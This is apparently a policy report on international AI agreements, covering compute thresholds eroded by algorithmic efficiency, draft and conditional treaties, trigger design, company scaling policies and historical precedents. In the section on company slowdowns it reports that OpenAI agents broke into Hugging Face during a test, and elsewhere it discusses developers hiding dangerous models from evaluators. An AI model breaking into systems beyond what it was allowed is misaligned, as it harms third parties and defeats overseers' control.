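The estimate is very uncertain because the first number comes from only three families. Plausible values of *g* range from 1 (no progress) to 50, depending on the family. The central figure rises to about 9 for the models with the most efficient algorithms, rather than the most capable ones. Earlier progress was slower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. It halved every 16 months, so *g* was about 1.7.

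The MIRI draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and allows training up to 10^22 FLOP without oversight. The table applies the formula to the higher threshold.

| Efficiency gain per year (*g*) | Equivalent of 10^24 after one year | After three years | Time until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^23 | 8.9 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 years |
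| 9 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 2.1 years |
| 50 | 2 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^18 | 1.2 years |

MIRI published the draft in November 2025, so the first year has already passed. If *g* is 6, a developer who stops at the limit today gets the capability that would have taken 6 × 10^24 FLOP a year ago. That is more than DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) or gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), both of which were over the limit when MIRI chose it. At that rate, by the middle of 2028 a developer could reach the prohibited level of capability with 10^22 FLOP without having to tell anyone. The 16 chips that the draft lets people keep outside monitored facilities would then need a week to do this, instead of two years.

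Scher and colleagues expected some of this. They wrote that models trained at the limit would be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement took effect, and that negotiators could change the numbers.

But reducing the thresholds makes them harder to enforce. The lower one would have to fall from 10^22 to 4.6 × 10^19 operations after three years. A single chip performing 10^15 operations per second could do that much work in 13 hours, and inspectors can't approve every job of that size.

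The draft's restrictions on research are supposed to slow the decay, but they do nothing until the agreement is in force. Suppose governments adopt the draft after three years, and the restrictions then cut *g* from 6 to an invented 1.5. Six years after MIRI wrote it, the original limit would be too high by a factor of

6³ × 1.5³ = 216 × 3.4 ≈ 730.

If governments had adopted it at once, the factor would have been 1.5^6, or about 11. Almost all of the damage happens before adoption.

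The formula also assumes that algorithms improve equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that it may be wrong because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If that is typical, low thresholds decay more slowly than high ones, and the figures above for 10^22 FLOP are too pessimistic.

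### What happened to 10^26

Laws have the same problem. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model using the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's executive order. The law counts operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the total includes reinforcement learning, so it is comparable with California's count. Some of these models had advanced the frontier.

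A threshold of 10^26 therefore no longer separates the most capable models from the rest. Anthropic is probably still covered as a company, because SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold. A reply to the post argues that the largest Claude models probably were above it. But duties that apply to individual frontier models would not cover Anthropic's models below the threshold, and the law would not apply at all to a competitor whose capable models all stayed below it.

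Lawmakers could copy the EU and lower the threshold to 10^25. If *g* is 6, this tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months of progress. It would also bring in more companies, which David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports him as saying that a 10^25 cutoff could burden smaller developers and that leading models use around 10^27. Orrick had similarly warned that a fixed line would catch more developers as computing became more plentiful. Such a line can catch well-funded latecomers while missing the most efficient laboratories.

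The LessWrong post calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on compute verification. That overstates the harm to the MIRI draft, whose limit is a hundred times lower than 10^26, but the disclosure makes it more likely that small hidden facilities will matter sooner.

### Partners and precedents

An agreement can become outdated when the countries involved change. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in July 1991, and the Soviet Union dissolved five months later. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had to take over the Soviet obligations in a further protocol, and the treaty took effect only in December 1994.

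Draft AI agreements also assume a particular balance of power. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO countries and China would sign and that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. Finke notes that what each government wants from an agreement may depend heavily on the size of that gap. The United States might accept a clause while it is ahead and view the same clause very differently if China catches up.

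Several of the treaties that MIRI's drafters copied have ended. START I, the model for the chip registers, expired in 2009, and the INF Treaty, the model for monitoring factories, collapsed in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Drafters can still copy the wording, but they lose the inspectors with recent experience and the argument that rival powers accept such inspections today.

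### Rules for an industry that did not arrive

Drafters can also overestimate how fast a technology will develop. *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Maas, 2024) gives the deep seabed mining rules in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as an example of international lawyers acting too early.

In the 1970s, mining companies expected to start collecting nodules of nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese from the ocean floor soon. Governments wrote detailed rules for this industry. An International Seabed Authority would license mining, limit production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land, and run its own mining company, called the Enterprise. A private miner would have to survey two sites, give one to the Authority, and possibly sell its technology to the Enterprise.

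The United States voted against the convention, and Britain and West Germany refused to sign it, mainly because of these rules. Metal prices then fell, and commercial mining never started. The convention reached the 60 ratifications it needed in November 1993, but nearly all of them came from developing countries, which could hardly have paid for the Authority and the Enterprise on their own.

Governments had been discussing how to fix the seabed rules since 1990. On 28 July 1994, less than four months before the convention took effect, they adopted a second agreement that overrode many of them. It dropped the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology, postponed the Enterprise, and gave the largest economies more power to block decisions. Countries that had already ratified the convention could sign the new agreement and become bound by it a year later without ratifying again.

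The repair led most industrial countries to join, though the United States still has not. It also removed much of what developing countries had bargained for in the 1970s. Detailed plans for a joint AI laboratory or for sharing its profits could also need repair, since they too depend on guesses about an industry's future costs and methods.

### Keeping the limit current

Drafters could keep the limit from becoming outdated by defining it in terms of what a model can do, because that definition stays valid however little compute the model needs. Finke's examples are an AI that can replicate itself without help, do a large share of today's intellectual work, or carry out cyberattacks of a given severity.

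A limit based on what a model can do also gives the parties much less certainty than one based on training compute. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, but it learns what a model can do only by testing it afterwards, when the dangerous model may already exist. The result also depends on how the model is tested. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so two inspectors who allowed the same model different amounts could honestly disagree about whether it was legal.

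OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a measure between the two, in which AI companies would set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that pretraining loss leaves out what a model later learns through reinforcement learning. A company could stay within the limit and still make its models far more capable. Agreements would therefore probably still have to use compute first, to select which models undergo capability tests.

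A second fix is to put the thresholds in an annex that a technical body can change. Governments then don't have to ratify every revision, but they must accept a limit without knowing its future level. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China each a veto over lasting changes, which protects them from surprises but also lets either keep an outdated limit in place. The annex could instead contain the formula, so that everyone knew the schedule. But if the formula set *g* at 6 and the true figure was 2, the limit after three years would be 27 times stricter than necessary. A better compromise would let the technical body move the threshold within a fixed range each year and require a vote for any larger change.

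An annex helps only after adoption, so until then someone has to keep rewriting the draft. If *g* is 6, a threshold drifts by a factor of two every four and a half months, so an annual revision leaves it up to six times too high. California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* at least sets a schedule for considering revisions. It requires the state's Department of Technology to send the legislature recommendations on the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after, though legislators may do nothing with them.

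Redrafting creates little uncertainty for the parties because nobody is bound yet, but a ministry that studied last year's version has to check what changed. Drafters could limit this by leaving the articles alone and revising a single page of numbers. They could also leave the number blank and define the limit as the compute needed at signature to match a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in November 2025. Governments would then have to agree on a figure during a crisis, using estimates as far apart as 1 and 50.

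### Deciding when to relax the limits

A draft also has to provide for relaxing stricter limits once they are no longer necessary. Finke calls the conditions for raising a compute limit *relaxation conditions* and looked for precedents in START, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear ban treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None specifies what would have to be achieved for the treaty to end. They mostly set rules for how a dissatisfied country can leave.

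The arms treaties usually let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The notice period is six months in START and the ABM Treaty, three in New START and the Biological Weapons Convention, and twelve in the nuclear ban treaty. The United States used the clause to leave the ABM Treaty in 2002, and many countries still do not accept that North Korea validly left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

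Finke grades seven possible conditions on four criteria, and ranks accuracy first. An accurate condition captures whether the danger has fallen, even when companies try to game it. The condition should also preserve countries' sovereignty by leaving them a plausible way out, be verifiable, so that everyone can tell when it has been met, and have a successful precedent, in that order of importance.

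| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
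| Progress in safety research and society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leave the conditions to a later decision | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The medium grade for an absence of incidents seems generous. As Finke acknowledges, a quiet period under strict limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them, and someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an incident. Progress in preparedness measures the right thing, but nobody has agreed on how much is enough. An expert council could decide, though governments may not want to be bound by its view of the risks.

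Finke therefore recommends starting the restrictions immediately and settling on the conditions for relaxing them later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to agree to these conditions, and if they could not, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

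A fixed term gives governments a date they can plan around, and they may sign more readily for five years than for an unlimited period. Companies can plan around the date too, and Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand. Requiring agreement also favours any government that wants the restrictions to end, since it can reject both the conditions and the extension.

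After five years, an unchanged compute limit would allow almost 7,800 times as much effective training as on the first day if *g* is 6, and 32 times as much even if *g* is 2. Finke's plan concerns when to raise the limit, but keeping it as strict as it was at the start would require lowering it regularly.

After extraordinary events, a country could leave earlier by giving four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months to build, so the signatories would have time to leave and stay ahead. In an earlier study of 86 international agreements, about 28% had shorter notice periods. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

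MIRI's stricter exit terms would deter a government from leaving to race ahead, but they might also deter governments from joining. A four-month notice period makes signing less risky for each country but gives it less assurance about the others, because a rival could announce its departure and start training without limits before a replacement agreement was ready.

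## Signing in advance: agreements that start on a trigger

Even a well-maintained draft has to go through adoption, signature and ratification after a crisis. With a conditional agreement, governments complete these steps beforehand, and the main obligations begin only when a trigger occurs. Defence pacts work this way. NATO's founding members agreed in 1949 to treat an attack on one of them as an attack on all, and the alliance first invoked this commitment after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

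Chatham House suggests a small version for AI, in which governments would agree on "red lines" in advance and crossing one would activate a particular protocol, such as a duty to report threats involving AI-designed biological weapons. Drafters can postpone the most contentious questions, but a state that signs a conditional agreement has to decide now what it will give up.

Such an agreement has six parts:

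- The trigger, which is the event or finding that activates it.
- Detection: who is in a position to notice the trigger.
- Declaration: who decides officially that it has occurred.
- The obligations that then become binding.
- How long they last.
- How they end.

The people who detect a trigger may be different from those who declare that it has occurred. A company's own engineers may be the first to know that a model is dangerous, while a committee of rival governments decides whether that activates the agreement.

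### Before anyone knows who will be ahead

The main argument for signing early is that states accept even-handed terms more easily when they don't know whom the terms will hurt. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this a veil of uncertainty in *The Reason of Rules* (1985).

Suppose two states consider a treaty that would pause AI training after a trigger. The numbers are invented. The pause makes each state safer, which is worth 5 to each. The state that is ahead loses 8 because its lead shrinks, and the state that is behind gains 4 by catching up. If *p* is a state's chance of being ahead when the trigger occurs, its expected gain from signing is

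5 − 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 9 − 12*p*.

If each state has an even chance of being ahead, both expect to gain 3 by signing, so both sign. A state that is certain to be ahead expects to lose 3, so it refuses. A state expects to gain from signing only if its chance of being ahead is below 75%.

Finke assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months, which puts frontier AI close to the bad case. But *p* concerns the day of the trigger, which could be years away, and American officials may be much less sure who will lead then. A distant trigger therefore makes signing easier, but it also makes the text more likely to be out of date when it takes effect.

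The follower could also offer the leader something in return for signing, such as access to its markets. In the example, a state that is certain to be behind gains 9, so it could offer anything worth between 3 and 9 and both would still benefit.

However, uncertainty only helps get the agreement signed. By the time the trigger occurs, everyone knows who is ahead, and the leader has a reason to deny that it has occurred or to withdraw. The agreement needs a trigger that is hard to deny and a withdrawal process slow enough that leaving isn't worthwhile.

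### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In November 2024, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed the best-known conditional agreement on AI in Time magazine. The signatories, including at least the United States and China, would halt potentially unsafe training once government AI safety institutes judged that AI had come too close to escaping human control. Developers could continue with general-purpose AI if they showed that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year.

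Scholefield and colleagues developed the idea in 2025 after reviewing the other proposals. They found wide support for compute thresholds but disagreement over who should have to prove what. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would unambiguously convince policymakers of a danger, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe, though they accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. The UK's institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

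The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend therefore combines three kinds of audit for anyone developing models above a compute threshold:

- Safety institutes or other public bodies test the model during development, with access to its inner workings.
- Auditors check the developer's information security, since thieves could strip the safeguards from a stolen model. Accredited private firms could do this.
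- Auditors check how the developer manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants.

The treaty leaves the FLOP threshold to safety institutes, which would choose it, decide how to calculate it and revise it. Unlike several earlier proposals, the treaty makes no exception for a joint international laboratory.

Only the pause depends on a trigger. As soon as the treaty applies, the audits begin, and cloud companies must identify their customers and report how much computing they use. If the safety institutes then conclude that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the states must make sure that its development stops, even if no disaster has happened. The *Time* version would have halted all potentially unsafe training, while the 2025 version pauses only the model judged to pose that risk.

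This is more practical than most conditional agreements because inspectors would already be at work when the trigger came. It also means governments face much of the political difficulty on the first day. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's summary pointed out that dominant countries are usually reluctant to give up their advantage, as the large polluters have been over climate change.

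The declaration is the weakest part. Security rules may let each institute closely examine only the models made in its own country, so the institutes would have to accept each other's results. An American agency would decide whether to stop an American company, and China would have to trust the agency's judgment when it decided not to. China had no official safety institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though five Chinese institutions shared similar functions. Their recommendations also do not specify how many institutes must agree, how long a pause lasts or what evidence would end it.

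### What AI companies promised

AI companies have made conditional commitments about their own work. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones. Anthropic listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer.

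At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version of its policy also let it do so if any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI reserved a similar right, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection (Fortune, 2025).

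One of Anthropic's triggers did work in May 2025, when the company activated stricter safeguards, mainly against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. It couldn't tell whether a model had passed the threshold, so it activated them as a precaution.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on 24 February 2026, before its models reached the higher levels where a pause was most likely. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question either, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone.

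Williams and Freund report two further reasons. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less careful companies take the lead. It also recognised that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because the declaration could force it to stop.

According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders regarded the change as a broken promise, and some concluded that no company's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first, but decided that honesty about the constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still see a loss, because an actual pause would have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and a published risk report is unlikely to have the same effect.

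In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company promises to delay its most capable models if it is clearly ahead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It also promises to delay them if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. It makes no promise about a close race against careless rivals, where a treaty would be most useful, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing then as well.

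The same policy shows how hard it is to write a trigger. In April 2026 and again in July, Anthropic redefined its threshold for AI that automates AI research, and it acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Companies slowed down in 2026 at their own discretion. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Early evidence then suggested that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, when the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

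Since 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had required safeguards during the development of a model at the Critical level. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards. The company had defined the trigger in advance but had to work out much of the response under pressure.

In November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also described a delay in training, but Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) described a pause in general releases. A treaty would have to make clear whether training or releases must stop,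 because a company can hold back a release and keep training.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is dissatisfied with progress by January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This commitment is also conditional, but rivals can't rely on it because only Anthropic can say when the condition has been met, and it can end the pause whenever it likes.

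### A law that waited twenty years

Governments have more experience with triggers outside AI. The EU adopted its Temporary Protection Directive on 20 July 2001, after wars in Bosnia and Kosovo sent large numbers of refugees into countries with different rules. The directive lists what displaced people receive during a "mass influx": a residence permit, the right to work, housing, medical care and schooling for children. Member states had to put it into national law by the end of 2002.

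Protection starts only after a political decision. The European Commission has to propose it, and the Council, where national ministers vote, has to decide by a qualified majority that there is a mass influx. The directive sets no minimum number of arrivals. Italy and Malta asked the Commission to use it in 2011, when people were arriving from North Africa. In 2015, more than a million people reached the EU, many of them from Syria. The Commission did not propose using the directive either time, and in September 2020 it proposed repealing the directive.

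The directive was still in force when Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Commission proposed activating it on 2 March and ministers agreed the next day, by which time a million people had fled. The Council adopted the decision on 4 March, eight days after the invasion, and it took effect at once.

Governments could move this fast because they had settled the refugees' rights two decades earlier. But they had the same law in 2015, so politics must explain why they didn't use it until 2022. Poland and Hungary had resisted taking in refugees from other EU countries in 2015, but in 2022 they were among the first countries Ukrainians reached. Most Ukrainians could also enter the EU without a visa, so governments could not easily have kept them out.

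The protection has been harder to end than to start. It was to last one year and extend automatically for a second, after which the Council could add up to one more year. The Council has used that power repeatedly. In July 2025 it extended the protection to March 2027, five years after it began.

### Bonds that paid too late

The World Bank tried to take politics out of the decision. In 2017 it sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million of coverage through similar contracts called swaps. If an outbreak met certain conditions, the investors would lose some or all of their money and poor countries would receive it. In return, the bonds paid investors 6.5 or 11.1 percentage points more than a standard interest rate.

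A private modelling firm, AIR Worldwide, checked the conditions, so no government had to vote. For a coronavirus, the main ones were:

- at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak;
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank;
- at least 20 deaths in a second such country;
- a sufficient rate of growth.

China passed 250 deaths from COVID-19 around the beginning of February 2020. The 12-week wait lasted until late March, and AIR Worldwide's first calculation then showed that the outbreak was not growing fast enough in the eligible countries. On 17 April the firm confirmed that the outbreak had met every condition. This was 108 days after its official start and 11 weeks after the WHO declared an emergency. By then the world had more than 2 million confirmed cases.

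The facility paid $195.84 million, the most it could pay for a coronavirus, to 64 countries, or an average of

$195.84 million ÷ 64 ≈ $3.1 million each.

The World Bank completed the transfers only in September. Ebola had killed more than 2,200 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, but the bonds paid nothing for that epidemic because fewer than the required 20 people died in a second country. A separate cash fund did send money.

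The conditions were strict partly because looser ones would have made the bonds riskier, and donors would have had to pay investors more. Negotiators of AI agreements would face similar pressure to set strict conditions, since a government gives up less by accepting a trigger that is unlikely to occur.

| Part | Temporary Protection Directive | Pandemic bonds, for a coronavirus | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
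|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "mass influx", with no number | Deaths, spread, growth and a 12-week wait | An unacceptable risk from a model |
| Detection | Member states and the Commission | Official outbreak data | Audits during development |
| Declaration | A vote by ministers | A calculation by a private firm | A judgement by safety institutes |
| What becomes binding | Residence, work, housing, care and schooling for refugees | Payment to poor countries | A pause in the model's development |
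| Duration | One year, with extensions | A single payment | Not specified |
| End | Time limit or a vote by ministers | Bonds matured in July 2020 | Not specified |

Ministers could activate the directive within days, but for twenty years they chose not to. The bonds' payout did not depend on anyone's willingness, but nobody could speed it up when the emergency was obvious. Experts at safety institutes would use their judgement, and they might act sooner than ministers and more flexibly than a formula, as long as governments accepted their findings.

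### Four ways a trigger can fail

Suppose the United States and China agree to stop all training above a compute threshold for 90 days if any AI model can break into a well-defended power grid without human help. Safety institutes test 20 new models a year on a simulated grid. The figures that follow are invented.

**Too low.** If each harmless model has a 5% chance of failing the test by mistake, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

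1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Two countries would shut down an industry for three months in most years for no reason. After one or two of these shutdowns, companies would press their governments to withdraw, and officials might ignore a real alarm.

The trigger can be set too high. For example, the parties could require two institutes to reach the same result separately. The chance of a false alarm would drop to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% per model, or about 5% a year. But if each institute recognises a dangerous model 80% of the time, both will recognise it only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and the second test causes a delay. These figures assume that the institutes make independent mistakes. If they used the same simulation, false alarms would fall by less.

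Results from a simulated grid are open to dispute because they may not hold for a real one. If a Chinese institute reported that an American model had broken into a simulated grid, the model's developer could reply that the simulation was too easy or that a person had helped. Anthropic could not always settle such questions about its own models, even with full access and no foreign government involved.

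The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand on the test, the testers and a deadline for the decision. They could also agree to treat a model as dangerous unless its developer shows otherwise. That would make it harder to block the trigger by arguing, but it would also cause more false alarms.

A company can easily hide a dangerous model. It can test the model half-heartedly, since small changes to the instructions a model receives can significantly alter its score, or use the model internally and never submit it for testing. The treaty's design affects how tempting this is. If only the country that reports a dangerous model has to stop, reporting honestly means losing the race. If every country has to stop, the one that reports loses less, though the leader still gives up more than the others.

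Independent evaluators working inside the companies would make it harder to hide a trigger event. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. The parties could instead choose a trigger that outsiders would notice, such as an attack on another company's computers, but the agreement would then start only after someone had been harmed.

A country that is behind has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate a test result or even stage an incident so that the agreement freezes its rival's AI development. This is another argument for making more than one institution responsible for declaring that the trigger has been met.

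All four problems are smaller when the first response is limited. In the example, an alarm from one institute could halt only the model concerned for two weeks and let foreign inspectors examine it. The 90-day pause for everyone would begin only if a second institute confirmed the result. False alarms would still be common, but they would rarely stop the whole industry. OpenAI did something similar in August. After determining that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools, without waiting for proof. The incident hotline that the United States is setting up with China could carry such a first warning.

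### Choosing between them

States could use both methods. They could sign conditional duties that impose little burden, such as emergency inspections, and keep the broader limits as a draft until they are willing to accept them.

| | Ready draft | Conditional agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Speed after a crisis | Governments still have to adopt and ratify it, which can take months or years | Can start within days, but a strict trigger or a reluctant vote can delay it |
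| Political cost now | Low, since nobody is bound | High, since governments must ratify it and show what they would give up |
| Adaptability | High: negotiators can rewrite it to fit the crisis | Low: it covers only the events it describes, unless the trigger is left vague |
| Credibility | Low: rivals can't rely on a text that nobody has signed | Higher, but a party may deny the trigger, hide it or withdraw |
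| Risk of misuse | Frightened leaders may adopt a text that doesn't suit the crisis | A party may fake or exaggerate the trigger to hold back a rival, or keep emergency measures going |

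## What governments adopted after ChatGPT and after the 2026 incidents

Governments have had two recent chances to take up prepared ideas on AI. The first followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which made AI an urgent subject for heads of government within months, though it was not a disaster. The second followed a series of incidents in the summer and autumn of 2026. For each measure that resulted, one can look for the closest earlier text, find out who wrote it, and compare it with the measure. A close match shows that the idea was available but doesn't prove that officials worked from that text, so the order of events matters too.

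### Five measures after ChatGPT

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The bill sorted AI systems by their intended use, so it did not fit models that people can use for almost anything. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked the EU that year to cover such models. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the EU Council instead drafted an article that largely exempted them. The French presidency proposed obligations for them in May 2022. EU governments agreed on a version of the bill on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, so officials must have written nearly all of it beforehand.

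The European Parliament added its own duties for developers of "foundation models" in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules with codes of conduct. Under the final deal, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and respect copyright. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must also test them for serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Negotiators settled on that threshold only in the last weeks of talks. They also let companies show compliance by following a code of practice, which gave the three governments part of what they wanted.

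President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 combined several older elements. In July the White House had persuaded seven AI companies to promise security testing before release and better protection for model weights. The order required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report their plans, security measures and test results to the government. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23.

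The higher figure, 10^26, had appeared less than four months earlier in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper gave it as an example of where regulation might begin. It also discussed licences for developers, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recommended to the Senate in May. The White House adopted reporting but not licensing. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for legal authority, so it did not need a vote in Congress. A further rule, on foreign customers of American cloud companies, built on an order that Donald Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term.

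China's regulator relied even more on existing rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China had required companies to register recommendation algorithms since March 2022, and it issued rules on "deep synthesis", or AI-generated media, on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release. It published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and final ones in July. The measures reused the registry and the security assessments from the earlier rules.

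Chinese companies and academics objected to the April draft, and the regulator softened it. The draft would have required providers to guarantee that their output was true and accurate, but the final text requires them to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The regulator also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content, and exempted developers who did not offer a service to the public. It kept the requirement that content reflect "core socialist values".

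The G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023 and published a voluntary eleven-point code of conduct on 30 October, the same day as Biden's order. Its drafters said the code builds on the OECD's 2019 AI principles, but its content is closer to the eight promises that the White House had obtained in July. Nearly all of those promises reappear, including the ones on testing, security, public reporting and labels for AI-generated content. The G7 added points on technical standards and on protecting personal data and intellectual property.

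Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. It also turned its £100 million taskforce on foundation models into the AI Safety Institute, which would test frontier models. The institute began without any legal power to demand access to a model, so it depended on companies' cooperation. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had urged governments to build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do. The Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called for a national AI safety laboratory in June 2023, after the government had set up the taskforce.

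| Measure | Months after ChatGPT | Who wrote the closest earlier text | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures, July 2023 | 7 | The same regulator | Still the basis of Chinese policy; regulators added compulsory labels for AI-generated content in 2025 |
| US executive order, October 2023 | 11 | Researchers and company staff (threshold); the White House and AI companies (testing) | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
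| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | 11 | The OECD; the White House and AI companies | Still voluntary, with company reports through the OECD since 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | 11 | Researchers and a think tank | Renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with a narrower focus on security |
| EU rules on general-purpose models, May 2024 | 18 | EU governments and the European Parliament | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |

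All five measures had a recognisable predecessor, but officials had written much of the earlier material themselves. Officials also mostly used existing procedures and powers: a bill halfway through the EU's legislature, a Chinese registry, an American statute from the Korean War and a regular summit. Outsiders had the most influence over specific parts, such as the American threshold and the idea of a public testing body.

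The executive order was the least durable. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finalised its rule requiring developers to report regularly. The 10^26 figure survived because California's legislators copied it into SB 53.

The EU has kept to its timetable for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. The summits also lost some support when the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the third one, in Paris in February 2025.

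### The pause that nobody could enact

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not stop voluntarily. No company stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium.

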